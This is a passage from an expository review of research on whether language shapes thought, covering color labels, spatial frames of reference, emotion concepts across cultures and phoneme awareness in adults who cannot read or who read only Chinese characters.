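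In the simulation, connections between neurons become stronger when the neurons are active together. If two shades have the same label, the neurons for that label become linked to both, so the two patterns of activity overlap more. Different labels make the patterns overlap less. After labeling, the distance between the network's responses to the two blues was 11.93 in the Russian copy and 7.92 in the English one, while the distance between the greens was almost the same in both. In the visual areas alone, the distance between the blues was 7.27 before labeling. It rose to 7.62 with two labels and fell to 7.02 with one.

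The simulation shows that ordinary learning rules could let a label change how a network represents a color, but it is weaker evidence that this happens in people. Tomasello and colleagues supported the model by showing that it reproduced the pattern Thierry's group found in Greek speakers, but Martinovic and colleagues failed to find that pattern in Russian speakers. The lasting change in the model's visual areas also fits poorly with the finding that remembering digits removes the Russian speakers' advantage. Links between colors and words could still explain that advantage if remembering digits keeps people from using those links. Simulating the digit task in the same network would show whether the labels' effect disappears there too.

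## Does language decide how people remember locations?

Speakers of different languages describe locations in very different ways, and in some experiments they also remember locations very differently. These differences are more striking than the effects of color words. They may be surprising, since every animal that moves has to keep track of where things are.

A frame of reference is the system of axes that people use to say where something is. Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, use the example of a ball next to a chair. People can describe this scene in three frames, and the frame determines whether the description stays true if the viewer walks around to the other side or somebody turns the chair around.

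| Frame | Description | If the viewer walks to the other side | If somebody turns the chair around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The ball is to the left of the chair | False | Still true |
| Absolute | The ball is north of the chair | Still true | Still true |
| Intrinsic | The ball is at the chair's front | Still true | False |

English speakers can use all three frames of reference, but they rarely use the absolute frame for small things close by. In *Turning the tables*, Li and Gleitman (2002) had pairs of American students describe pictures of a toy girl and an umbrella to each other. The descriptions were egocentric 82% of the time, intrinsic 18% of the time, and never absolute.

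### Languages that do without left and right

Tseltal is a Mayan language of southern Mexico. In Tenejapa, where researchers have studied it most, the land slopes down from south to north. Speakers call south "uphill" and north "downhill", and use one word, "crossways", for both east and west. Brown (2012), in *Time and Space in Tzeltal*, gives the example of a machete standing "downhillwards" of a doorway. Speakers also use these words on flat ground. Levinson and colleagues describe a Tenejapan in an unfamiliar city at night who asked whether the hot tap on a sink was the uphill or the downhill one. Tseltal speakers use the intrinsic frame too, but they have no conventional way to say that a tree is to the left of a house from where they are standing.

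Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language, also relies on fixed directions. Researchers filmed a storyteller telling the same story twice, two years apart. His gestures kept every direction the same, showing a boat rolling over toward the west both times.

To talk like this, people have to know which way they are facing almost all the time. Someone who remembers a childhood bedroom only in terms of left and right can't work out later which wall was on the north side. Levinson and colleagues argue that speakers of these languages must therefore remember fixed directions from the start, in case they want to describe a scene later. This is a plausible way for a language to affect memory, but it only shows that speakers have to remember fixed directions. They may still remember left and right as well.

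### The rotation task

Levinson and his colleagues developed a test in the early 1990s to find out which frame people use when they aren't talking. For example, a woman faces west at a table where a toy cow, pig and horse stand in a row, all facing to her right, which is north. She memorizes the row, and an experimenter takes the animals away. After a short delay, she turns around to face east, walks to a second table and tries to make the same row again. If she remembered the animals as facing right, she will point them to the right, which is now south. If she remembered them as facing north, she will point them north, which is now to her left.

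Both answers are correct, and the experimenter doesn't say which one to give. In the standard version, participants also have to pick the right three animals out of four, so they tend to think the test is about which animals were there and in what order. The task mainly shows whether people used left and right. It can't always distinguish the absolute frame from the intrinsic one, because someone who points the animals north might be thinking of them as facing some object.

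In 1998, Eric Pederson and colleagues reported results for five languages. Speakers of Dutch and Japanese, who usually describe such scenes egocentrically, mostly kept the animals facing the same way relative to themselves. Speakers of Tseltal, Arrernte (from Australia) and Longgu (from the Solomon Islands) mostly gave absolute answers, keeping the animals facing the same compass direction. The researchers tested 40 Dutch speakers aged 21 to 77 and excluded two who pointed the animals in one fixed direction whatever they had seen. A random sample of 20 of the others averaged only 0.55 absolute answers in five trials. According to Li and Gleitman, the overwhelming majority of the Tenejapans gave absolute answers quite consistently. The wider research program covered more than 20 languages and found similar patterns in other tasks, such as recognizing the path of a toy man through a maze.

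### Blinds, ducks and a fourth animal

Li and Gleitman suspected that the surroundings mattered more than the language. The Tenejapans had done the task on their hill, near a large house, while the Dutch had done it in a laboratory. So Li and Gleitman kept the language constant and changed the setting. Ten American students did the task in a nearly featureless room with the blinds down, ten in the same room with the blinds up and a view of the university library, and 20 on a lawn surrounded by buildings. With the blinds down, the students answered like the Dutch. In the other two settings, about half gave absolute answers. The difference between the lawn and the closed room was statistically significant, but the effect of raising the blinds fell just short of significance.

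The researchers then put identical toy ducks on the two tables. Twenty students had the ducks on their right at both tables and answered like the Dutch. Another 20 had the ducks at the south end of both tables and answered like the Tenejapans. Li and Gleitman concluded that people choose a frame to suit the landmarks around them. They also cited evidence that nine-month-old infants and laboratory animals switch frames depending on where researchers test them, which language can't explain.

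Levinson and colleagues replied that the setting could not explain their original results, because the Arrernte speakers had given absolute answers in a room without windows. They also tested 20 Dutch students outdoors among familiar campus buildings, who averaged only 0.60 absolute answers in five trials, about the same as indoors. They suspected that the American students had noticed both answers and tried to guess which one the experimenter wanted. In the settings with visible landmarks, 70% of the students had asked for clarification.

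Levinson and colleagues argue that the students treated the ducks as part of the scene. A student who remembers that the animals were facing the ducks is using the intrinsic frame, which English speakers use all the time. The researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch students. Ten of them received only the three animals they needed, as in Li and Gleitman's version, and followed the ducks on an average of 3.8 of five trials. Another ten had to choose from four animals, which gave them slightly more to remember. They followed the ducks on an average of only 1.0 of five trials and relied on left and right instead.

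This is a good answer to the duck experiment, but it also raises a problem for the original study. The Tseltal speakers were the first group tested, and they too received only three animals, so their results come from the easier version that Levinson and colleagues consider too transparent. The other groups in the 1998 study had the standard version, so this doesn't explain away the overall pattern. It does make the comparison between Dutch and Tseltal speakers less reliable than it looks.

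Neither set of experiments shows why communities differ. Levinson and colleagues point out that three Mayan peoples who live in similar environments use different frames: Mopan speakers use only the intrinsic frame, Tseltal speakers also use the absolute one, and Yucatec speakers use all three. So the landscape can't be the whole explanation. *Reference frames in language and cognition* also documents populations in which speech and memory don't match. Researchers have disagreed about which frame Yucatec speakers prefer, and Le Guen (2011), in *Speech and Gesture in Spatial Language and Cognition Among the Yucatec Mayas*, argues that settling this requires studying gestures as well as speech.

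### When only one answer is right

A task with two correct answers shows which answer people prefer, but not whether they could have given the other. In 2011, Peggy Li and colleagues gave Tseltal speakers problems that had only one correct answer. Some required the speakers to remember positions relative to their own bodies, and others required fixed directions. The speakers solved the body-based problems easily, and generally did better on them than on the fixed-direction problems, which matched their language. Li and colleagues suggest that when a task has two correct answers, people have to guess what the experimenter means by "the same", and their guess depends on how people around them usually talk.

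This is strong evidence against the idea that people can't think in terms of left and right without words for them. Bohnemeyer and Levinson defend a weaker claim, that language works like expertise and makes people better at using the frame they practice most. A study of schoolchildren by Daniel Haun and colleagues supports this claim. Dutch children preferred the egocentric frame, while children from a Namibian community whose language favors fixed directions preferred to use fixed directions. The children found it hard to switch and made more mistakes when the researchers told them to use the other frame. It is not clear why these children struggled when the Tseltal adults did not, but the tasks differed, and children may also be less flexible.

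Haun and colleagues had earlier tested every kind of great ape with a hiding game. The apes saw something hidden under one of several cups, then moved to a different position and searched another set of cups. Both the apes and German four-year-olds did better when the right cup was in the same place relative to the surroundings than when it was in the same place relative to their own bodies. If humans inherited this preference, it is Dutch and English speakers who have learned to override it, presumably with help from their language or another part of their culture.

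### Different frames on different axes

Most of this research used rows that ran from left to right. In *Different reference frames on different axes*, Pitt, Carstensen and colleagues (2022) tested whether people use the same frame for a row that extends away from them. The participants were Tsimane', who also took part in the counting studies. In one task, 30 adults touched one of five identical cups, turned around and touched "the same" cup at another table. In the other, 25 of them memorized a row of three objects and rebuilt it. The table shows the more common kind of answer and its share of the answers that fitted one frame or the other. "Environment-based" covers landmarks, such as a door, as well as fixed directions.

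| Task | Row from left to right | Row from front to back |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the same cup | 71% environment-based | 76% egocentric |
| Rebuild the row | 62% environment-based | 86% egocentric |

The 62% did not differ reliably from an even split, but the other three results showed clear preferences. In both tasks, about two-thirds of individuals also shifted toward egocentric answers when the row ran from front to back. If speaking a language gave people one habitual frame of reference, the direction of the row should not have mattered.

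Missing words can't easily explain the result either, since 92% of the participants could correctly name their left and right hands. Pitt and colleagues think that people use whichever axis they find easiest to tell apart. Left and right are easier to confuse than front and back, which is why children write "b" for "d". People get better at telling left from right when they learn to read, and in the cup task, Tsimane' adults with more schooling showed less difference between the two axes. This could also explain why Dutch and Japanese speakers, almost all of whom can read, prefer the egocentric frame. However, Levinson and colleagues found no general link between literacy and the choice of frame in their samples.

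To see whether speech showed the same pattern, Pitt and colleagues had 36 other Tsimane' adults describe arrangements of a toy pig and chicken to a partner behind a screen. The adults used more egocentric language for the front-back axis when they said which way the animals were facing, but the axis made no clear difference when they said where the animals were. In the memory task, the axis had affected both direction and position. So the way people talked resembled the way they remembered, but not closely enough to suggest that one simply reflects the other.

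In a later experiment, 110 adults had to put one object in the right place on a grid-like array. Many used the surroundings to decide how far left or right it should go, and their own bodies to decide how near or far. Both American and Tsimane' participants did this. *Across Cultures, People Combine Reference Frames to Orient Themselves*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Pitt as saying that people need to integrate both frames of reference to move through the world. On this evidence, it is a mistake to classify whole peoples as egocentric or absolute thinkers.

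### Does time follow space?

If people learn a spatial habit from their language, they might apply it to other subjects, such as time. Gaby (2012), in *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, asked people in an Australian Aboriginal community to lay out cards in order, such as photographs of a crocodile at different ages. Three people who spoke only English always laid them out from left to right. Six who also spoke Kuuk Thaayorre, which relies on fixed directions, tended to lay them out from east to west, whichever way they were facing. Kuuk Thaayorre has no expressions that describe time as moving west, so the speakers must have got the idea from elsewhere, perhaps from how they talk about space. The comparison was well designed, because the two groups lived in the same place and had similar jobs and education, but it included only nine people.

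Studies of Mayan languages have not found the same thing. Tseltal speakers can talk about the future as uphill, but Brown found that this had little influence on how they arranged events in nonverbal tasks. Yucatec speakers often use fixed directions when gesturing about space, but *No Metaphorical Timeline in Gesture and Cognition Among Yucatec Mayas* (Le Guen and Pool Balam, 2012) found no sign that they place time along any line.

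### Finding a hidden object in Nicaragua

Dutch and Tseltal both have a complete and consistent way to describe locations, so comparing their speakers can only show whether it matters *which* system people have. To test whether having a system matters at all, researchers need people whose language is still developing one. The first cohort of signers in Nicaragua never settled on a consistent way to show left and right, but the second cohort did.

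*Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers et al., 2010) compared adults from the two cohorts. The two groups came from the same culture and had started signing at the same age, about ten years apart. Medical Xpress (2010) describes the tests. In the first, each participant stood in a small room with three black walls, one red wall and a cup in every corner. The experimenter hid an object in one cup, for example to the left of the red wall, then blindfolded the participant and turned them slowly until they lost their bearings. In the second test, the experimenter hid the object in a small model of the room and rotated the model while the participant was blindfolded.

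The second cohort did better on both tests, although the first cohort was older and had been signing for longer. Signers who marked left and right more consistently were better at searching the real room. Success with the rotated model instead correlated with how consistently signers mentioned the object that a location was relative to, such as the wall. If the second cohort had just been better at tests in general, we would not expect each skill to correlate with a different part of the language.

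According to National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, first-cohort signers took a long time on the task and said it was hard. When they were wrong, they chose the other three corners about equally often. Young children, by contrast, use the shape of the room and ignore the red wall, so they often choose the diagonally opposite corner, which looks the same if you consider only wall lengths.

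Language may help with this task without supplying words for left and right. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) hid a sticker in a similar room and asked four-year-olds to find it. The children searched much better if the experimenter said she was hiding the sticker "at the red wall" or that the red wall could help them find it. Telling them to look at the pretty red wall did not help. So the children needed to know that the wall was relevant, and a sentence was a convenient way to tell them.

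The adults in Nicaragua had no such hint, and nobody assigned them to learn either version of the language. The second cohort's signing was richer in many ways, any of which could have helped. There is also some evidence on the other side. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* reports that deaf people who learned Turkish Sign Language late remembered left-right relations in pictures as accurately as native signers. But their language had an established way to express left and right, which the first cohort in Nicaragua lacked. Testing Tseltal speakers in the room with the red wall would help, because they have a consistent spatial language but no usual way to say "left of the red wall".

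### Concept or habit?

Language could affect thought as a lens that makes some distinctions stand out, or as a toolkit that gives people an additional way to represent what they perceive (Ünal and Papafragou, 2016). The rotation task fits the lens account better. Infants and other animals can use more than one frame without any language, and even Levinson and colleagues think that all three frames probably have an innate basis. Tseltal speakers could use left and right when they had to. Language therefore doesn't supply the frames, but it probably influences which one people use when nothing else forces the choice, as do literacy, landmarks and the direction of the row.

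The Nicaraguan results fit the toolkit view better. The first-cohort signers had found their way around a city for decades, so they clearly had spatial concepts. They seem to have lacked a reliable way to combine a landmark with a direction and remember the result while someone spun them around. Number words seem to help people remember exact quantities in much the same way.

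## Are emotion concepts learned from a culture?

Suppose a large dog runs barking at a woman in a park. Her heart speeds up, she has a tense, unpleasant feeling, and her eyes widen, which people nearby may take as an expression of fear. She may also recognize that she is afraid, remember other times she was afraid and expect to calm down once the dog has gone, all of which require a concept of fear. Someone who had never learned the word "fear" would surely still run, but it is less obvious that they would have a concept that groups this dog with a cliff edge and a difficult exam. Researchers disagree about which of the four components (bodily reaction, feeling, expression and concept) are the same in all humans, and most of their experiments concern expressions.

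### Two theories of emotion

Basic emotion theory, linked with the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that evolution gave all humans six separate emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. As *The Confrustion Constellation* summarizes the theory, an emotion has a characteristic speed of onset and duration, an automatic judgment of the situation, and responses that occur together. On this theory, when a dog charges at a woman, her brain detects a threat and sets off a fear response. Her heart speeds up, her body prepares to flee and her eyes widen. Other people can recognize the fear in her face without being taught. Ekman thought of each emotion as a family of related states that experience can shape, but on his theory the word "fear" only names an emotion that people already have.

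According to the theory of constructed emotion, which Lisa Feldman Barrett developed with Kristen Lindquist and others, the brain predicts what the body will need and adjusts it in advance. For example, it raises blood pressure just before a person stands up (Lindquist, 2026, *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*). When the dog appears, the woman's brain gets her body ready to run. She senses the changes as affect, a general feeling with a valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and a level of arousal (how worked up she is). A pounding heart and an unpleasant feeling could equally be part of anger, so this is not yet fear. Her brain then uses concepts from past experience to predict what the sensations mean in this situation and what she should do. If it groups them with earlier cases of fear, she experiences fear. If the prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it, and over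 time such revisions change the concept.

Words matter in this theory because cases of fear have little in common. A frightened person may run, freeze, attack or smile, so a child could not find the category just by noticing which cases look or feel alike. *The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) describes the word as "glue" that holds these different cases together. A shared name may have done the same for the dissimilar objects called *tacok* in the infant experiments.

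Basic emotion theory and the theory that emotions are constructed both allow that people everywhere can tell a pleasant expression from an unpleasant one. They disagree about finer distinctions, such as between a scowl and a pout. If basic emotion theory is right, people should see these as different emotions whatever their culture or vocabulary. If emotions are constructed, the distinction should depend on the concepts people have learned. People should make it more easily when they hear emotion words, and be unable to make it if they lose those words. Weaker versions of the universal view require only that people from different cultures agree more often than they would by chance.

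### Sorting and naming faces

Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, compared 54 Himba people from remote villages in Namibia with visitors to a science museum in Boston. Participants sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same emotion. In the photographs, six people each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted freely, while the others heard words for the six categories before and during the task.

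Without the words, the Americans separated the smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces but mixed pouts with wrinkled noses. The Himba grouped smiles together and wide-eyed faces together but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. With the words, the Americans' piles matched all six categories, while the Himba still had clear groups only for smiles and wide eyes.

So even the Americans did not find all six categories until someone named them, which is a problem for the idea that the faces are enough. But the results are also a problem for a theory that relies on words. The Himba's language has translations of all six words, yet hearing them helped the Himba little. A translation of "disgust" may cover different situations than the English word does, or go with different faces. The overall effect of words was also small. People who heard the words scored 59% on a measure of how consistently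 they kept each posed emotion together, compared with 54% for the others, and the difference was not quite statistically significant.

In a later study, Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues' (2020) *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, researchers showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans and asked what each pictured person was feeling. The Hadza of northern Tanzania lived mainly by hunting and gathering at the time. The last column of the table shows how often the Hadza used their word for anger.

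| Face | Expected label | Americans who gave it | Hadza who gave it | Hadza who said "anger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowl | Anger | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose | Disgust | 69% | 0% | 17% |
| Wide-eyed gasp | Fear | 67% | 7% | 21% |
| Smile | Happiness | 78% | 44% | 2% |
| Pout | Sadness | 76% | 12% | 26% |
| Wide eyes | Surprise | 76% | 15% | 12% |

On average, the Americans gave the expected label 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. The Hadza did as well as the Americans with the scowl, but they also applied the word for anger to a quarter of the pouts.

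These figures probably understate what people understood. The Hadza often described what a person was doing instead of what the person felt, as the Himba had done when naming their piles. 42% said that the pouting person was crying. Gendron and colleagues point out that describing an action is different from inferring a feeling, but someone who sees a crying face may also know that the person is sad. If "crying" counts as correct, up to 54% of the Hadza were right about the pout. Their language may also have limited their answers, since a Hadza dictionary contained only 21 words that clearly referred to mental states. But more generous scoring doesn't change the result for the wrinkled nose, because nobody called it disgust or mentioned smelling something or vomiting.

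### A fearful face that looks threatening

Free naming exaggerates disagreement if people lack the right words. But Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea disagreed with Western expectations even when they only had to point to a face. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 young people, aged about 9 to 15, to choose the face of someone who felt a particular emotion. They could pick one of six photographs, say the right face was missing, or say they didn't know.

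All of them chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. But only 6% chose the scowl for anger, while 56% chose the wide-eyed gasp, which is supposed to express fear. When another 36 had to find a person making a threat, 69% chose the gasp.

The researchers had not expected this result, so they ran a second study with 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents. This time they told a story about someone who was going to attack and offered four pictures of a man's face to choose from. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, about three times the rate expected from guessing. The Spaniards chose the scowling face most often, but only 47% of them did so.

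This is some of the best evidence that a face can mean different things in different places, because the result held up with new participants, a new poser and no emotion words that a translator could have distorted. It doesn't show that Trobrianders have a different concept of anger or fear. They seem to understand that attackers are dangerous and angry, but to expect a different face from them. Māori dances use a similar face, with the tongue out, to intimidate an audience. The gasp was also the face Trobrianders most often chose for fear, at 39%.

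The psychologist Disa Sauter questioned whether Crivelli's results were consistent from one paper to another, according to Suttie (2017). Two other possible limitations are that the photographs showed Westerners posing and that the participants were young. Crivelli and colleagues say the gasping-face result agrees with their earlier work in *Reading emotions from faces in two indigenous societies* (2016), for which they tested 68 other Trobriand children and adolescents and 113 Spanish ones.

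### How much does above-chance agreement show?

The best-known support for basic emotion theory comes from Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea. According to *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, people there reliably recognized Americans' posed expressions. Ekman also asked them to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognized many of the resulting expressions. The second result is particularly useful because the people making the faces were not copying a Western photograph.

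In the recognition tests, though, people had to match a face to a story or word from a short list. This lets them rule out answers they have already used or choose the least bad option, which they can't do when naming faces freely. Gendron and colleagues cite an experiment in which this method made even invented emotions look universal. If only one of the faces is smiling, people can match it to "happy" by recognizing only that it is pleasant.

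To separate these possibilities, the Hadza study included a second experiment in which people heard a story about an emotion and chose between two faces. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the faces showed similar arousal but one was pleasant and the other unpleasant, the Hadza chose the expected face 77% of the time. When the faces matched in both pleasantness and arousal, they chose it 64% of the time. The Americans chose it 87% of the time in both cases.

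A score of 64% is reliably better than guessing, as a weaker version of the universal view predicts, although Gendron and colleagues see little evidence for universal emotions in these results. Contact with other cultures may explain some of this accuracy. Hadza who spoke little Swahili and had never been to school were reliably above chance only for fear, at 65%. They scored 58% for anger and 60% for disgust, but with only 27 people in this group, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to recognize those emotions. Participants could also have chosen wide eyes for a story about danger simply because a person in danger needs to look around.

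Researchers have had a similar argument about voices. In 2010, Sauter and colleagues told Himba participants short stories, such as one about meeting a dangerous animal, and asked which of two sounds fitted. The Himba chose the expected sound, such as a scream instead of a sigh, more often than chance. In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues asked 24 Himba and 24 Americans to name the emotions in sounds that English speakers had made. The Himba described laughter as amusement or happiness 79% of the time, more often than the Americans did. But for seven of the nine emotions they gave the expected label less than 5% of the time, although about half of their answers had the right valence.

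When other Himba participants chose between two sounds, they beat chance only if the sounds differed in valence but not in arousal. Gendron and colleagues conclude that people across cultures hear valence, not specific emotions. But if the Himba were using valence, they should also have succeeded when the sounds differed in both valence and arousal. Gendron (2015) reports that Sauter, Ekman and two colleagues replied in 2015 that a new analysis of their original data ruled out valence as the explanation. The evidence from voices therefore doesn't settle the question.

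Acted sounds may also be a poor test. *Vocal communication across cultures* suggests that people may find deliberate vocal expressions from a distant culture harder to identify than spontaneous ones. The same review describes a compromise, dialect theory, in which groups develop different styles of a shared expression, much as they develop dialects of a language. Under this theory, people should recognize their own group's expressions more accurately but should not confuse frowns with smiles.

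Jessica Tracy, another defender of universal expressions, told Suttie that people blind from birth can produce a recognizable display of pride. They can't have copied it by watching others, so this is good evidence that people don't have to learn every expression by sight. But an expression could be innate even if the concept is not. People could raise their arms after winning without having a concept that also covers pride in a child or a well-built house.

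### Words that cover several emotions

Researchers can compare emotion concepts by studying vocabulary instead of faces. Languages often use one word for two meanings that other languages have separate words for, which linguists call colexification. Persian, for example, has a word that can mean grief or regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that can mean grief or anxiety. This suggests that Persian speakers have tended to connect grief with regret, while speakers of the Dargwa dialect have tended to connect it with anxiety. If many unrelated languages use the same word for two emotions, people in many places have probably found those emotions similar.

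Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, used this method on 2,474 spoken languages. They found that the connections between emotions varied widely, and that geographically closer language families had more similar patterns. But every family separated emotions mainly by valence and by how physically activated a person is.

The study covers far more cultures than any experiment with photographs. Most other computer analyses of language in psychology cover only one culture, since English speakers probably account for more than 99% of that research (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2021, *From Text to Thought*). The geographic pattern suggests that people partly learn how to group emotions from their neighbors and ancestors. We would expect the shared structure if affect were universal and people learned the finer categories.

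But people may be able to tell two emotions apart even if their language uses one word for both. English speakers use "funny" for both jokes and strange engine noises, and they seldom confuse the two. Two emotions might also share a word because of an old association that speakers no longer notice, or because one often leads to the other. Basic emotion theorists can accept all the results and still say that everyone has the same emotions and that languages name them differently. The results are better evidence about how cultures organize emotions than about whether people need words to have those emotions.

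### Learning emotion words and losing them

Children's first emotion categories are broad. *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss* (Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues, 2014) summarizes research on this by Sherri Widen and James Russell. Two-year-olds who know only the words "happy" and "sad" call smiling faces happy and all unpleasant faces sad, including scowls and wrinkled noses. As they learn "angry", "scared" and "disgusted", they divide the unpleasant faces further, and by about seven they reliably tell sad, angry, scared and disgusted faces apart.

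This is only weak evidence that learning emotion words divides children's broad emotion categories into narrower ones. A child who doesn't know the word "angry" can't call a face angry, even if she can tell it from a sad one. She might also form the concept first, which then makes her ready to learn the word. To show that the word comes first, researchers would have to teach it to some children and not others, then test both groups without asking them to name emotions.

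Experimenters can directly change how easily adults access a word. When people say "anger" aloud 30 times, the word briefly seems to lose its meaning, and they become slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces show the same emotion. Words may also affect feelings. In another experiment, people exposed to words about fear before hearing unpleasant music then avoided risks more than people exposed to words about anger. But all these adults had learned the concepts long before, so, as with the Russian blues, the results show only that people use words during a task.

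Semantic dementia provides a more drastic test, because people with this progressive brain disease lose the meanings of words while their vision and reasoning remain fairly good for some time. Lindquist and colleagues asked three patients, E.G., F.Z. and C.P., to sort photographs of posed faces into whatever groups seemed meaningful. Healthy people of similar age made almost eight piles on average. E.G. made three, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough". F.Z. and C.P. each made four, and C.P. called hers "funny/happy", "regular", "not up" and "really not up at all". The patients kept smiles separate from unpleasant faces but often grouped different unpleasant expressions together.

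They could see the differences between the faces. When the researchers began each pile with an example photograph, E.G. matched every face correctly and the others improved. F.Z. and C.P. still couldn't sort by emotion when they were given six emotion words for the piles, so they weren't just choosing a simpler way to sort. This is good evidence that recognizing a face as angry takes more than seeing it clearly.

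It is much weaker evidence that words are what the patients were missing. Semantic dementia also damages nonverbal knowledge, such as what objects are for, so the patients may have lost their concepts of anger and disgust along with the words. The comparison with healthy people was also rough. F.Z. and C.P. sorted only 36 photographs, while the healthy group sorted a larger set. C.P. mixed unpleasant faces more than the healthy group did, but the difference was not quite statistically reliable.

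Which side of the brain is damaged also seems to matter. The three patients had damage mainly on the left. *A tale of two hemispheres* compared 12 patients like them with 10 whose damage was mainly on the right, and found that those with right-sided damage were worse at recognizing happiness and anger. Their trouble with anger remained after the researchers adjusted for how well they processed faces and meanings in general. Miller, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found similar difficulties with emotional faces in semantic dementia, Alzheimer's disease and another form of dementia, and traced them to different cognitive problems. Losing emotion words can't fully explain such difficulties.

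### What do the two sides still disagree about?

The current constructionist position allows biology a large role in emotion. Lindquist thinks valence and arousal probably arise from prediction itself. She suggests that a feeling is pleasant when the brain's predictions fit the situation and unpleasant when they fit badly, although people can also feel terrible about something they predicted exactly. On her account, specific emotion concepts are cultural tools that spread because they help people handle recurring situations. Some of these situations occur everywhere, which would explain why so many languages have a word for something like anger.

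Lindquist gives an example in which the body's reaction seems to vary with the concept. Americans tend to connect anger with blocked goals and violated rights, while Japanese people connect it more with damaged relationships and a wish to repair them. Anger is associated with inflammation in the United States but not in Japan. She suggests that the American concept prepares the body for a fight. That may be so, but the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect inflammation.

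According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, recent versions of basic emotion theory allow the situation to influence how people interpret a face, but still treat typical expressions as signals of specific emotions. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) offers a different biological account, in which emotions depend on rewards and punishers, the things an animal will work to get or avoid. Positive feelings can come from receiving a reward or escaping an expected punisher. Different combinations could produce different states, such as fear when a punisher is coming and frustration when a reward doesn't arrive, and an animal wouldn't need words to be in these states.

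Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to call an emotion. Rolls could say that a rat expecting a shock is afraid, while a constructionist could agree about everything in the rat's body and behavior and still deny that it has the human category of fear. The disagreement about concepts is more substantial, and the cross-cultural studies can't resolve it, because the Himba, Hadza and Trobrianders all have languages with emotion words. Comparing them with Westerners can show that cultures teach different emotion concepts, but not that people need a language to form one. Adult homesigners would make a better test, because they have watched other people's faces all their lives without learning a conventional language. If they sorted scowls, pouts and gasps into separate piles and could match each pile to suitable events, that would show that people can make those distinctions without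 a conventional emotion vocabulary.

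## Do people who cannot read have the concept of a phoneme?

The concept of a phoneme is easier to study than emotion concepts because many adults who speak fluently have never learned to read, while people without emotion words are hard to find. A phoneme is the smallest unit of speech sound that distinguishes words. "Bat" and "cat" have three phonemes each and differ only in the first.

Infants can hear the difference between "bat" and "cat". But a person can hear it without knowing which part of the words differs, just as someone can tell two soups apart without knowing which ingredient differs. To work out what remains of "bat" without its first sound, a person has to treat that sound as a separate part of the word. Psychologists call this ability phoneme awareness.

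The concept of a phoneme is harder to grasp than most readers would guess. According to Kolinsky and Tossonian (2022), in *Phonological and orthographic processing in basic literacy adults and dyslexic children*, phonemes do not correspond to stable stretches of sound, and some are impossible to pronounce alone. For example, anyone who tries to say just the first sound of "bat" will add a vowel.

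### Portuguese adults who had or had not learned to read

Children's phoneme awareness improves sharply at about age six. *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* (Morais, Cary and colleagues, 1979) describes a game in which American children tapped once for each sound in a word. None of the nursery school children could do it reliably, compared with 17% of kindergarteners and 70% of first graders. But first graders are older than kindergarteners and are also learning to read, so either age or learning to read could explain the improvement.

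Morais and colleagues tested 60 adults from a poor farming area of Portugal. Thirty could not read, and the other 30 had learned in adult classes at the age of 15 or later. Each person had to add a consonant to the beginning of what the experimenter said, or remove one. They first practiced on 15 examples, such as adding "p" to "alhaço" to make "palhaço" (clown), and the experimenter corrected their mistakes. In the test, some items were real words, such as "uva" (grape), which becomes "chuva" (rain). Others were made up, such as "osa", which becomes "posa". The made-up words matter more, because people might get from "uva" to "chuva" just by thinking of a word that sounds similar.

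With made-up words, the adults who could not read were right 19% of the time, and those who could read were right 72% of the time. Half of the nonreaders got every made-up word wrong, but none of the readers did. People who had learned to read after 25 did about as well as those who had learned earlier. Growing up and speaking a language for decades are evidently not enough to make most people aware of phonemes.

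The two groups may have differed in other ways, though. Adults who sign up for reading classes and finish them could be more able than those who don't, and they get used to doing exercises for a teacher. They might have learned to read because they were already good at noticing sounds.

### Chinese adults who could read without an alphabet

*The ability to manipulate speech sounds depends on knowing alphabetic writing* (Read, Zhang and colleagues, 1986) avoided much of this problem by testing people who could all read. A Chinese character stands for a whole syllable with a meaning, not for a phoneme. Since 1958, Chinese primary schools have taught pinyin, which spells Chinese with the Roman alphabet, for about four weeks before teaching characters. Most people who finished primary school before 1958 learned only characters.

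The researchers gave a similar task to 30 cooks, gardeners, tailors and other workers at a university in Beijing. The table shows both studies.

| Group | People | Correct with made-up words | Correct with real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, could not read | 30 | 19% | 36% |
| Portuguese, learned to read at 15 or later | 30 | 72% | 89% |
| Chinese, read characters only | 18 | 21% | 37% |
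| Chinese, had also learned pinyin | 12 | 83% | 93% |

People who read only characters did about as badly as Portuguese adults who could not read, despite an average of seven years at school and about 40 years of reading. So learning to read does not by itself make people aware of phonemes. They seem to need a script that represents phonemes. Talent and motivation are unlikely to explain the difference between the Chinese groups, because whether people had learned pinyin depended mainly on when they were born.

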